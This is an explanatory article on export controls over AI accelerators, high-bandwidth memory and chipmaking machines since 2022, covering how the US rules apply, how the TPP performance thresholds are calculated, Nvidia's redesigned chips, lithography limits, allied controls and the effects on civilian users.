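# Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and their effects on civilian users

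## What is controlled, who makes it and how the law works

An export control is a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to other countries. Governments have long applied such controls to weapons and to dual-use goods, which have both military and civilian uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence and to the machines that make advanced chips, mainly to keep both out of China. Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the most important machines, have added their own controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain most of the American rules.

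Most buyers of AI chips and chipmaking equipment are civilians. A chip that could help a military laboratory simulate a warhead can also run translation software and weather models, and a machine that etches circuits for AI chips can also etch them for phone chips. Controls on these goods therefore affect people governments did not intend to restrict.

### The chip and the steps that produce it

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic used in AI. Training or running a neural network requires vast numbers of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done in parallel. An ordinary processor performs a few at a time, while an accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 or H200 performs many thousands at once. BIS decides which chips count as advanced mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation,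 and by their TPP per unit of chip area.

Production begins with design. Engineers describe the circuit in code, and specialised software turns the code into a layout that a factory can print. Nvidia designs its accelerators and owns no chip factory. Most industry estimates for 2024 and 2025 put its share of data-centre accelerator revenue at 80 percent or more.

A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, then fabricates them on silicon discs called wafers. Over several months, machines coat each wafer with thin films, print patterns on it with light, etch the patterns into the film and inspect the result, repeating the cycle layer by layer. TSMC of Taiwan took about 70 percent of the world's foundry revenue in mid-2025 and had an even larger share of the most advanced production. The machines also come from a few firms. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme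 ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, and it sells most of the previous-generation deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, lead in equipment for depositing and etching films. Tokyo Electron of Japan dominates the equipment that coats wafers with light-sensitive material, and KLA, also American, sells more than half of the inspection equipment.

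An accelerator sits idle if data reaches it too slowly, so its maker surrounds it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that deliver data far faster than ordinary modules. Three companies make nearly all HBM. In mid-2025 SK Hynix of South Korea held around 60 percent of the market, and Samsung, also South Korean, and the American firm Micron held about 20 percent each, though that split changes quickly. The last step is packaging, in which a manufacturer mounts the accelerator and the memory on a shared base that connects them with thousands of very short wires. TSMC also does much of this work, and companies known as outsourced assembly and test firms do the rest.

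This concentration makes controls practical. To keep EUV machines from a country, a government has to restrict only ASML, because buyers have no other supplier. The concentration also spreads the effects well beyond the target. TSMC makes phone and car chips as well as accelerators, and the three HBM makers also supply the memory in most of the world's laptops and servers. When a rule makes one of these firms screen its customers, hold back a shipment or move its production capacity, its other customers can rarely switch to a rival.

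### How the law applies to one chip

A company in California might design an accelerator that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a distributor ships to a data centre in Malaysia. Under BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, five facts determine what the parties must do: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. An item can be "subject to the EAR", which means that BIS has authority over it, and still not need a licence.

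The rules first apply to the California company before any chip exists. BIS's *Export* defines an export to include any shipment or transmission out of the United States, so sending controlled design files to Taiwan is an export of technology. Showing such technology to a foreign engineer in California also counts and is called a "deemed export".

BIS claims authority over the finished chip, even though it has never been in the United States, under the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out two ways for a chip to qualify. It may be the direct product of specified US technology or software, as a chip from a Californian design usually is. Or it may come from a plant in which a "major component" is the product of US technology. BIS defines a major component as any equipment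 essential to production, including testing equipment. Since practically every advanced factory uses American tools, the second route would cover the chip even if a Taiwanese engineer had designed it.

The qualifying chip must also meet a destination condition. As of November 2024, the rule for advanced computing chips applied to shipments to certain groups of countries, and to firms headquartered in China wherever they operated. It now applies worldwide, and according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the worldwide scope in its rule of 19 November 2026.

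A separate test, the de minimis rule, covers American parts inside foreign products. Under the August 2026 text of BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a foreign-made product generally stays outside US authority if controlled American content is 25 percent or less of its value, or 10 percent or less if it is going to a country under a near-total US embargo, such as Iran. A foreign-made chip covered by the advanced computing rule remains subject to the EAR even when it is built into a foreign-made board or server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). For some chipmaking machines bound for China, BIS has removed the percentage threshold, with exclusions for certain exporting countries, so a single listed American chip inside the machine is enough to bring it under US authority.

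Moving the chip from Taiwan to Malaysia is a reexport, the shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. The distributor looks up the chip on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and reasons for control, to find out whether it needs a licence. Advanced accelerators fall under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090, while goods without an entry are classed as EAR99 and usually need no licence. For most entries, the distributor then checks the reason for control against a chart of countries, but for advanced chips the regulations themselves specify the destinations.

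Until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the seller needed a licence to ship to about 40 countries. Malaysia was not among them. The seller also needed a licence for any destination if the customer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations), or in Macau. Since 19 November 2026, the shipment to Malaysia has needed a licence too, which BIS grants or refuses case by case. No licence is needed if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the seller files monthly reports.

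A licence exception, which is a standing permission for a defined kind of transaction, may still make an individual application unnecessary. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes one, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which covers private firms that develop, produce or store the chips and have no parent in an arms-embargoed country. The distributor might rely on it to send the chip to a Malaysian packaging plant, but not to a data centre that would run it.

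BIS also restricts exports by buyer. Its Entity List names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, often for items that others can buy without one. A footnote to some entries extends the foreign direct product rule to goods it would not otherwise cover. BIS took this step in August 2020, chiefly against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* confirms that the extended rule covers even unfinished wafers.

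The obligations continue after delivery. If the Malaysian operator later sells the server to another firm in Kuala Lumpur, or uses it for a different purpose, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer. Under the November 2026 rule, an operator that begins renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies may need authorisation for chips it has already installed.

### What governments say the controls are for

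BIS justifies the controls mainly on grounds of national security. The preamble to its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) lists the uses it fears: modernising China's armed forces, designing and testing weapons of mass destruction, and mass surveillance that violates human rights. BIS explains its restrictions on commercial goods by pointing to Military-Civil Fusion, a Chinese national strategy to remove the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. It reasons that selling to a civilian laboratory is a risk if the laboratory's results pass to the army.

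The same preamble also treats China's effort to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry as a threat in itself, because that industry would supply the military. This matters for civilians because a policy of slowing a whole advanced chip industry makes it harder to call the losses of its ordinary customers accidental. Members of Congress have stated an even wider aim. When the November 2026 rule came out, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race".

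BIS, which writes the US rules, has said that it calibrates its controls to affect advanced chip production "without significantly impacting global commercial supply chains". This describes the agency's intent, and the statement includes no measurements to support it. The Japanese and Dutch listings of advanced chipmaking equipment apply to all regions and do not single out China.

### The main rules, October 2022 to November 2026

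- **October 2022:** BIS required licences for advanced accelerators, computers containing them and certain chipmaking tools bound for China, and wrote two new foreign direct product rules to cover foreign-made goods.
- **July 2023:** Japan added immersion DUV lithography and other advanced chipmaking equipment to its control list.
- **October 2023, chips:** BIS rewrote the chip thresholds and, by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), extended the licence requirement to 43 countries.
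- **October 2023, tools:** In BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) the agency brought more types of chipmaking equipment under control.
- **April 2024:** BIS corrected and clarified both October 2023 rules.
- **September 2024:** The Netherlands added the same class of lithography equipment to its control list.
- **December 2024:** BIS placed controls on HBM and on more foreign-made tools, and added 140 parties to the Entity List, as *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) reports.
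- **January 2025, AI Diffusion Rule:** BIS announced worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with a cap for many countries, and for the weights (the learned parameters) of the most advanced closed AI models.
- **January 2025, foundries:** BIS added checks for foundries and packaging firms through BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
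- **May 2025:** BIS said that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **September 2025:** BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends list restrictions to firms that listed parties own by 50 percent or more, and later suspended it.
- **January 2026:** BIS moved licence applications for H200-class accelerators bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- **November 2026:** BIS restricted the renting of computing power to Chinese firms through data centres abroad, added licence requirements for Malaysia and several other countries, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

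The November 2026 rule took effect at once as an interim final rule, and BIS is taking comments on it until mid-January 2027.

### Civilian spillover and its four channels

Civilian spillover is a cost or shortage that a control imposes on non-military users, in the target country or elsewhere. It can reach them in four ways.

Users in the target country lose access directly. A Chinese hospital group, university or online shop that wants advanced accelerators must do without, pay more or accept a weaker substitute. How much of this loss counts as spillover harm, rather than as the policy working, depends on how far one accepts the Military-Civil Fusion argument that civilian computing in China ends up serving the army.

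Users in third countries face licence requirements, delays and refusals meant for others. Under the November 2026 rule, for example, advanced-chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot gain "authorized" status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), which expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved. Firms' caution also restricts trade beyond what the rules require. One commenter on the October 2022 rule warned that smaller firms unable to follow it would "over-comply" and stop lawful trade (BIS 2023). In its reply, BIS denied that the rules were that hard to understand, but simplified some of them.

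The controls also affect makers and buyers in the exporting countries. Chipmakers and toolmakers lose sales and pay for compliance, and the lost revenue or disruption may raise prices for their domestic customers. One commenter on the 2022 rule estimated that it affected tens of millions of components, programs and other items. A member of Congress relayed a constituent's fear that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American goods. These forecasts came from parties with an interest in looser rules, but BIS responded to the concern about breadth by replacing a control on everything containing an advanced chip with named entries in nine categories.

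A government targeted by export controls can retaliate by restricting its own exports, which can hurt people who never bought or sold an AI chip. China refines much of the world's gallium and rare earths. In December 2024, a day after BIS announced new controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Makers of LEDs, fibre-optic cable and flame retardants use those materials.

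## Setting the performance threshold for chips

BIS defines 3A090, the control category for advanced accelerators, almost entirely by numerical thresholds. In principle, an exporter can tell whether the law covers a chip by doing a short calculation from its data sheet. A designer can use the same thresholds to work out how much performance to remove to avoid the controls, as Nvidia has done several times since 2022.

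### How BIS measures a chip

The first version of the category, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), multiplied a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. Companies objected that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation". BIS accepted the point and in October 2023 substituted total processing performance, which counts only the multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C, the step that neural networks repeat most:

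TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Multiplying by the bit length puts chips that use different number formats on one scale. In BIS's own example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The exporter starts from the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, but must leave out gains from "sparsity", a technique for skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H100 with sparsity, so the exporter uses half that figure.

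The second measure relates computing power to size:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area (in square millimetres)

Applicable die area covers only logic silicon with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that foundries use in advanced processes. A designer therefore cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process. BIS introduced the density measure to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. A chip with a third of the A100's computing power on a third of its area would have a TPP of only 1,664, but three of them would together match one A100. The small chip would have the same density as the A100, about 6, which would bring it under control.

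The October 2023 text combines the two measures as follows.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first route | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a, second route | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first route | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second route | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

BIS reserved the first entry for the chips that worry it most. The second covers weaker chips that a well-funded buyer could still use to train large AI systems. A chip is exempt from both if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres and its TPP is below 4,800. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes of November 2026 includes no change to these figures.

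One commenter asked BIS to exempt civilian products that contain a single 3A090 chip from 4A090, the matching category for computers. BIS refused because sellers could then avoid the control by building chips into larger products. But it limited 4A090 to general-purpose computers, so the category excludes DNA sequencers, network security appliances, routers and switches.

### The sums for five chips

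The speeds below are Nvidia's published peak figures for 8-bit operations without sparsity, and the die areas are also published figures. The H100 and H200 figures are for the versions that plug into Nvidia's own server boards.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Position under the October 2023 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
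| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | outside both entries |
| RTX 4090 | 661 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, but not a data-centre chip |

*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP, the limit in the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, equals about 750 H100s or H200s. This independent estimate supports the H100 result, since dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 758.

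The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, exceeds the TPP threshold by 4 percent and the density threshold by 2 percent. BIS appears to have set both thresholds with that chip in mind. The H100 and H200 have identical scores because they use the same processor, although the H200 has more and faster memory.

### From the A800 to the H20

In October 2022, export controls covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. It had to score 4,800 on the arithmetic measure and be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, not counting traffic to its memory, according to ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The second threshold was included because developers train a large model on thousands of accelerators at once, and these must share partial results after every step, so slow links leave chips idle.

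Nvidia responded within weeks with the A800, an A100 whose chip-to-chip links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. In early 2023 it made the H800 by cutting the H100's links from 900 to 400. The limit of 600 gigabytes per second covered all of a chip's connections, including the one to the server. That connection adds 64 on the A800 and 128 on the H800, for totals of 464 and 528. Both chips kept all of the arithmetic speed that counts towards TPP.

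Slower links between chips turned out to be a modest handicap. BIS wrote in October 2023 that it had learned of chips outside the control with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, using software written to make the most of the slower links.

The October 2023 rule removed the data transfer-rate test from 3A090, which brought the A800 and H800 under control based on their computing performance alone. In the rule's preamble, BIS confusingly told one commenter that it was keeping the test in the revised entry, but the entry does not contain one. A transfer-rate test of 150 gigabytes per second remains in 3A991, a much less restrictive category.

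Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay under the new thresholds. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 at which the first route into 3A090.b begins. The second route starts at a TPP of 1,600 but requires a density of at least 3.2. A chip with the H20's TPP stays below that density only if its die is larger than 740 square millimetres, and the H20 uses the H100's 814-square-millimetre die with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. BIS wrote the density test to catch small, efficient chips, so it did not catch the H20, which is large and leaves much of its die unused. Because link speed no longer counted, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second, which it had cut for the H800.

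Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular cutoff to enable AI work in China, she would control its export the next day. But BIS did not require a licence for Nvidia's H20 until April 2025, when it notified the company by letter.

### Memory bandwidth

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance but reads its memory faster, at 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350. Memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed for running a finished model, but it matters less for training, which processes data in large batches that keep the arithmetic units busy.

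A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the chip must read essentially all of the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights stored in one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes and requires about 140 billion operations per token. This example ignores the other data that must share the chip's memory. The H20 can do 296 trillion operations a second, enough in principle for about 2,100 tokens. But it reads memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can read the weights only 57 times a second, and a single user gets at most 57 tokens a second. The H100 does arithmetic far faster, but its memory speed limits it to about 48.

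Operators narrow the gap by serving many users together, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each of them. This uses more of the arithmetic capacity, and with large batches the H100 regains much of its advantage. But each user's conversation also needs its own stored record, which the chip rereads for every new token. Long documents and models that write out long chains of reasoning enlarge that record, so the spread of such models since late 2024 has made memory more valuable.

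TPP measures a chip's peak rate of arithmetic and leaves out the time needed to move data to the processor. In 2022 and 2023 BIS explained its thresholds mainly by the danger of China training advanced models, and arithmetic was a reasonable proxy for that purpose. Nvidia's H20 stayed under the thresholds but was still useful for running trained models, which depends more on how fast a chip can read from memory.

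BIS has since added memory to its tests in two places, the first of which covers HBM sold as a component. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) created entry 3A090.c because advanced AI models need the capacity and speed that HBM supplies. Exporters had to comply from 31 December 2024. The entry covers stacks whose "memory bandwidth density", or bandwidth divided by area, exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A common HBM3 stack delivers about 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, a density of more than 7. The older HBM2 is typically just under 3. Each graphics memory chip on an RTX 4090 delivers 84 gigabytes per second from a package of 168 square millimetres, a density of 0.5, so the memory in gaming cards and ordinary computers falls far below the threshold. A licence exception covers stacks below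 3.3, with conditions on who buys and packages them.

This entry did not restrict the H20, because memory already packaged with an accelerator takes the accelerator's classification. The entry is aimed at firms that want separate memory stacks to mount beside their own processors.

The second change applies to finished accelerators. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) uses TPP and "total DRAM bandwidth" to determine which chips can have case-by-case review for China. Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined speed of the chip's connections to all its working memory, whether HBM or cheaper graphics memory. Applicants must also report link speed and memory capacity, and an independent American laboratory must confirm the figures on a sample from each shipment, whereas the 2023 method relied on the manufacturer's claims.

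### The RTX 4090

The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for gamers, video editors and designers, and many small AI developers use it too. Nvidia put it on sale at $1,599 on 12 October 2022, five days after BIS announced the first chip controls. Its arithmetic score was higher than the A100's, but the controls did not cover it because it had no fast links to other cards, only an ordinary 64-gigabyte-per-second connection to the computer.

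When BIS removed the interconnect bandwidth test a year later, the best gaming card on the market came under 3A090.a because its TPP was 5,285. BIS had exempted products outside data centres so that the control would not spread to more consumer chips as they improved, but the exemption stops at a TPP of 4,800, so it did not cover the card.

BIS created a licence exception for such cards, Notified Advanced Computing. Sellers had to notify BIS before the first shipment to China under a written purchase order, and BIS then had 25 calendar days to consult other agencies and either object or let the sale proceed. The exception did not cover military users or uses. Sellers did not have to notify BIS of sales to controlled destinations outside the arms-embargoed group, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) later moved those sales into a separate exception, Advanced Computing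 Authorized. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) reports that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 revised both exceptions.

The notification route depends on whether a company has "designed or marketed" a chip for data centres, so eligibility depends on the seller's business as well as the chip itself. Nvidia uses the same basic chip design in the RTX 4090, a gaming card, and the L40S, a data-centre product with a similar TPP, but only the RTX 4090 was eligible for the route. Nvidia's software licence for its gaming cards also forbids most use in data centres, which helps to show what the cards are for but does little to restrain a buyer in Shenzhen. In late 2023 the technology press described Chinese workshops that removed the processors and memory from RTX 4090s and remounted them on slimmer boards to fit several into one server.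 A narrower test would have to consider how buyers can use a card. BIS asked the public for suggestions on refining the exemption.

The notification route was poorly suited to retail sales because distributors could not know in advance whether BIS would object. Nvidia dropped the RTX 4090 from its Chinese range and introduced the RTX 4090 D at the end of December 2023. The new card had 14,592 processing cores instead of 16,384, which put its TPP at about 4,700, and Nvidia said it was about 5 percent slower in games. Its list price in China was 12,999 yuan, the same as the original's.

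The evidence on prices comes mostly from trade-press reports of retail listings. Between the announcement on 17 October 2023 and the arrival of the 4090 D, these reports described empty shelves at Chinese retailers and asking prices far above 12,999 yuan, in extreme cases more than three times that amount. The cards with the highest asking prices may not have sold. In the United States, where no control applied, the cheapest new RTX 4090s cost around $2,000 or more by the end of that year. Reporters blamed demand from China, but growing interest from AI hobbyists and Nvidia's preparations for a new range of cards could explain part of the rise. The effects of these causes can't be separated using retail listings alone.

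The lasting loss for Chinese gamers was small, and the worst effect was about ten weeks of shortages and high prices. People who used the card for AI work lost about 11 percent of its arithmetic speed. Nvidia took the same approach in January 2025 with the RTX 5090 D, which kept the full gaming hardware of the RTX 5090 but limited its AI arithmetic to a TPP of about 4,750. A second version that August reduced the memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes and the memory speed by a quarter.

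### A fixed line, a moving line or a cap on the total

A fixed threshold becomes stricter every year relative to the best chips on sale. This was part of the American purpose in 2022, when Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that a lead of only a couple of generations over rivals was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. A fixed threshold serves that goal without further decisions, and chip designers and foundries can plan around it.

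The threshold increasingly affects ordinary consumer goods. The total processing performance (TPP) of Nvidia's second-best gaming card rose from about 3,100 for the RTX 4080 to about 3,600 for the RTX 5080. At that rate, cards well below the flagship will eventually reach the threshold of 4,800. One commenter on the 2022 rule argued that the United States would struggle to keep its lead if it acted alone, alienated allies and stopped its companies from selling consumer technology abroad. BIS replied that it would review the numbers as technology changed. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reported that BIS expected to do so at least once a year.

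Governments have long adjusted such thresholds. For decades the United States has controlled powerful computers under limits agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adopted a new measure, adjusted peak performance, and new limits. The limit rose again after the group's 2015 meeting, according to BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*. It was 29 trillion weighted operations per second when companies commented on the October 2022 rule, and 70 trillion a year later. Ordinary computers had reached the old limits, and controlling them would have burdened many buyers for little military benefit.

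The January 2026 rule kept the licence requirement but allowed case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the change in a bureau statement (2026), saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". The limits closely match particular products. AMD's MI325X, which BIS named along with the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900, while Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, exceeds both limits.

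The change was a single decision about chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, and the rule contains no formula for raising the threshold again. A related test has automatic increases. Under its January 2025 rule for foundries, BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a unless the chip meets certain conditions. One is a transistor count below 30 billion, and for chips without HBM that limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. A schedule like this gives companies notice and spares ordinary products as they grow more complex, but BIS has to guess years ahead how fast those products will advance.

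The main objection to any threshold that rises as chips improve is that older chips still add computing power. An H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20, so allowing its sale to China would add a great deal to the country's total even if American companies had faster chips. A buyer with enough money and electricity can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

The third option is a limit on a system's total performance. Since 2022, BIS has defined a "supercomputer" as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 3,000 H100s reach either figure. One commenter said that the threshold was easy to reach and could then bar even a standard laptop used as part of such a system. BIS replied that the definition was clear enough.

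The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped many countries at about 790 million TPP each from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and exempted orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer. Holland & Knight confirm that BIS removed this small-order exception, called Low Processing Performance, when it rescinded the rule in November 2026. The January 2026 rule limits the combined TPP of a given chip model sent to China and Macau to half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States.

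A cap addresses the stated danger most directly, since the scale of a training run depends on the total computing power available. It is also the easiest of the three on small civilian users. A university that wants 64 H100s needs about one million TPP, which a limit set to stop the largest training projects could easily allow. But someone has to keep count of each buyer's chips after the sale, and a determined buyer can divide its orders among companies that appear unconnected. Like the per-chip test, a cap expressed in TPP also does not account for memory bandwidth. The H20 offers eight times as much memory bandwidth per unit of TPP as the H100, so a buyer who mainly wants to run models could get far more use out of the same allowance by choosing H20s.

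## Controlling chipmaking machines, parts and servicing

Limits on finished chips work only as long as Chinese factories cannot make equivalent ones. Governments therefore also restrict chipmaking machines and their parts, and the United States restricts the engineers who service them. Most of the dispute between the United States and its allies concerns lithography machines, because ASML makes the best ones and China cannot yet replace them.

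### How older machines make advanced chips

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on the lens:

Smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. Numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k reflects how well a factory uses the optics, and for a single exposure it cannot fall below 0.25.

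The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and immersion lithography, which keeps a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to allow an aperture of 1.35. The formula gives these machines a limit of 36 nanometres, and factories reach about 38. EUV light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres, so a standard EUV machine with an aperture of 0.33 has a limit of 10 nanometres and reaches about 13 in production.

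The finest metal lines in a 7-nanometre process have a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres ("7-nanometre" is a trade name, not a measurement of any part of the chip). An EUV machine can print those lines in one exposure. A factory with immersion machines has to print every other line, etch them, and then print the remaining lines in the gaps, which reduces the half-pitch from 38 nanometres to 19. TSMC used methods like this to make its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses them today because it has no EUV machines.

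Every extra exposure requires more coating, etching, cleaning and inspection, and uses machine time that could have gone to another wafer. Each exposure must also line up with the last to within a few nanometres, and misaligned patterns ruin chips. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that industry insiders put this method's yield, the share of chips that are usable, at about 40 percent, against the usual 80. That would double the cost of each good chip even if the wafers cost the same. SMIC does not publish its yields, so the 40 percent figure is an informed guess. The article also quotes David Dai of the broker Bernstein, who thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips any further with the tools they have.

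### Specification, factory and buyer

A government can control a machine by its specification, whoever the buyer is. BIS does this in entry 3B001 of its control list, which covers DUV machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less. BIS calculates the feature size with the formula above. Until October 2023 it set k at 0.35, which put immersion machines at 50 nanometres, outside the entry. It then lowered k to 0.25, which puts them at 36 nanometres, within the limit. Older DUV machines without the water layer are still outside it, at about 52 nanometres. The entry also has a limit for overlay, the error with which a machine lines up one exposure with another, and covers immersion machines with an overlay of 2.4 nanometres or less.

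An exporter can apply a control based on a machine's specifications without relying on the buyer's promises. But such a control also affects factories that use immersion machines to make 28-nanometre chips for cars and appliances. It doesn't cover machines just outside the limits, or the ordinary valves, pumps and spare parts that an advanced factory needs to keep running.

Controls based on what a factory makes fill that gap. BIS requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, if the exporter knows that it will help to make "advanced-node" chips in China. BIS defines these chips as follows:

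- **Logic:** chips from a process of 16/14 nanometres or less, or with non-planar transistors.
- **NAND, the flash memory used for storage:** chips with 128 or more layers of memory cells.
- **DRAM, the working memory of computers:** originally, chips with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Since January 2025, chips with a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 vertical connections through the chip.

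BIS dropped the half-pitch test for DRAM in December 2024. A standard DRAM cell occupies six squares whose sides equal the half-pitch, so a half-pitch of 18 nanometres gives an area of 0.0019 square micrometres, the limit BIS first chose. Six weeks later it raised the limit to 0.0026, which corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nanometres and so covers older DRAM. BIS aimed the limit on vertical connections at HBM, whose stacked chips need thousands of them.

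The weakness of this method is that it depends on what the exporter knows. A company can order a machine for a 28-nanometre line and later use it for a finer process. BIS therefore requires a licence for chipmaking tools and materials whenever the exporter cannot tell which kind of chip a Chinese factory makes. This closes part of the gap but hurts mature-node factories that cannot prove what they make.

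The Entity List applies to named parties, so it covers even goods for a listed company's oldest production lines. A seller only has to check a name, but the list does not cover new subsidiaries or any company BIS leaves off. When BIS added 140 parties in December 2024, it left out ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main DRAM maker.

### Three rounds of American rules

In October 2022 BIS added certain machines for depositing thin films to its control list and introduced the advanced-node rule. It also barred American citizens, permanent residents and companies from helping advanced Chinese factories without a licence, even by servicing a foreign machine with no American parts. Within days ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and American toolmakers withdrew engineers from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main NAND maker.

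A year later BIS exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in close partner countries, but the restriction still applied to American companies themselves. An American engineer at ASML could therefore serve a Chinese customer again, while a company in California still could not serve that customer.

The December 2024 rule added 24 types of equipment and three types of software to the controls, and extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made tools. BIS exempted exports from about thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, and left those governments to control their own companies.

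### What the Netherlands and Japan left open

The Dutch have barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. From September 2023 they also required a licence to export immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less, which covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. A year later they added two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, and in April 2025 some measuring and inspection equipment. Japan's list, in force since July 2023, covers 23 types of equipment, from cleaning to testing. Sellers can ship these to 42 friendly countries under simpler licences, but need individual approval for China.

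The lists overlap heavily with the American one. The larger differences lie in the controls on factories, companies and service work.

| | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Listed machines | Licence for China, usually refused | Licence for China, decided by each government |
| Unlisted goods for an advanced Chinese factory | Licence | No matching rule |
| Named Chinese chipmakers | Entity List | No matching list for tools |
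| Servicing machines in advanced factories | Forbidden to American toolmakers without a licence | Allowed |

Servicing matters more than machines or parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials are barred from servicing machines at Chinese factories known to make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so. Both keep full-time staff at their customers' plants to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns.

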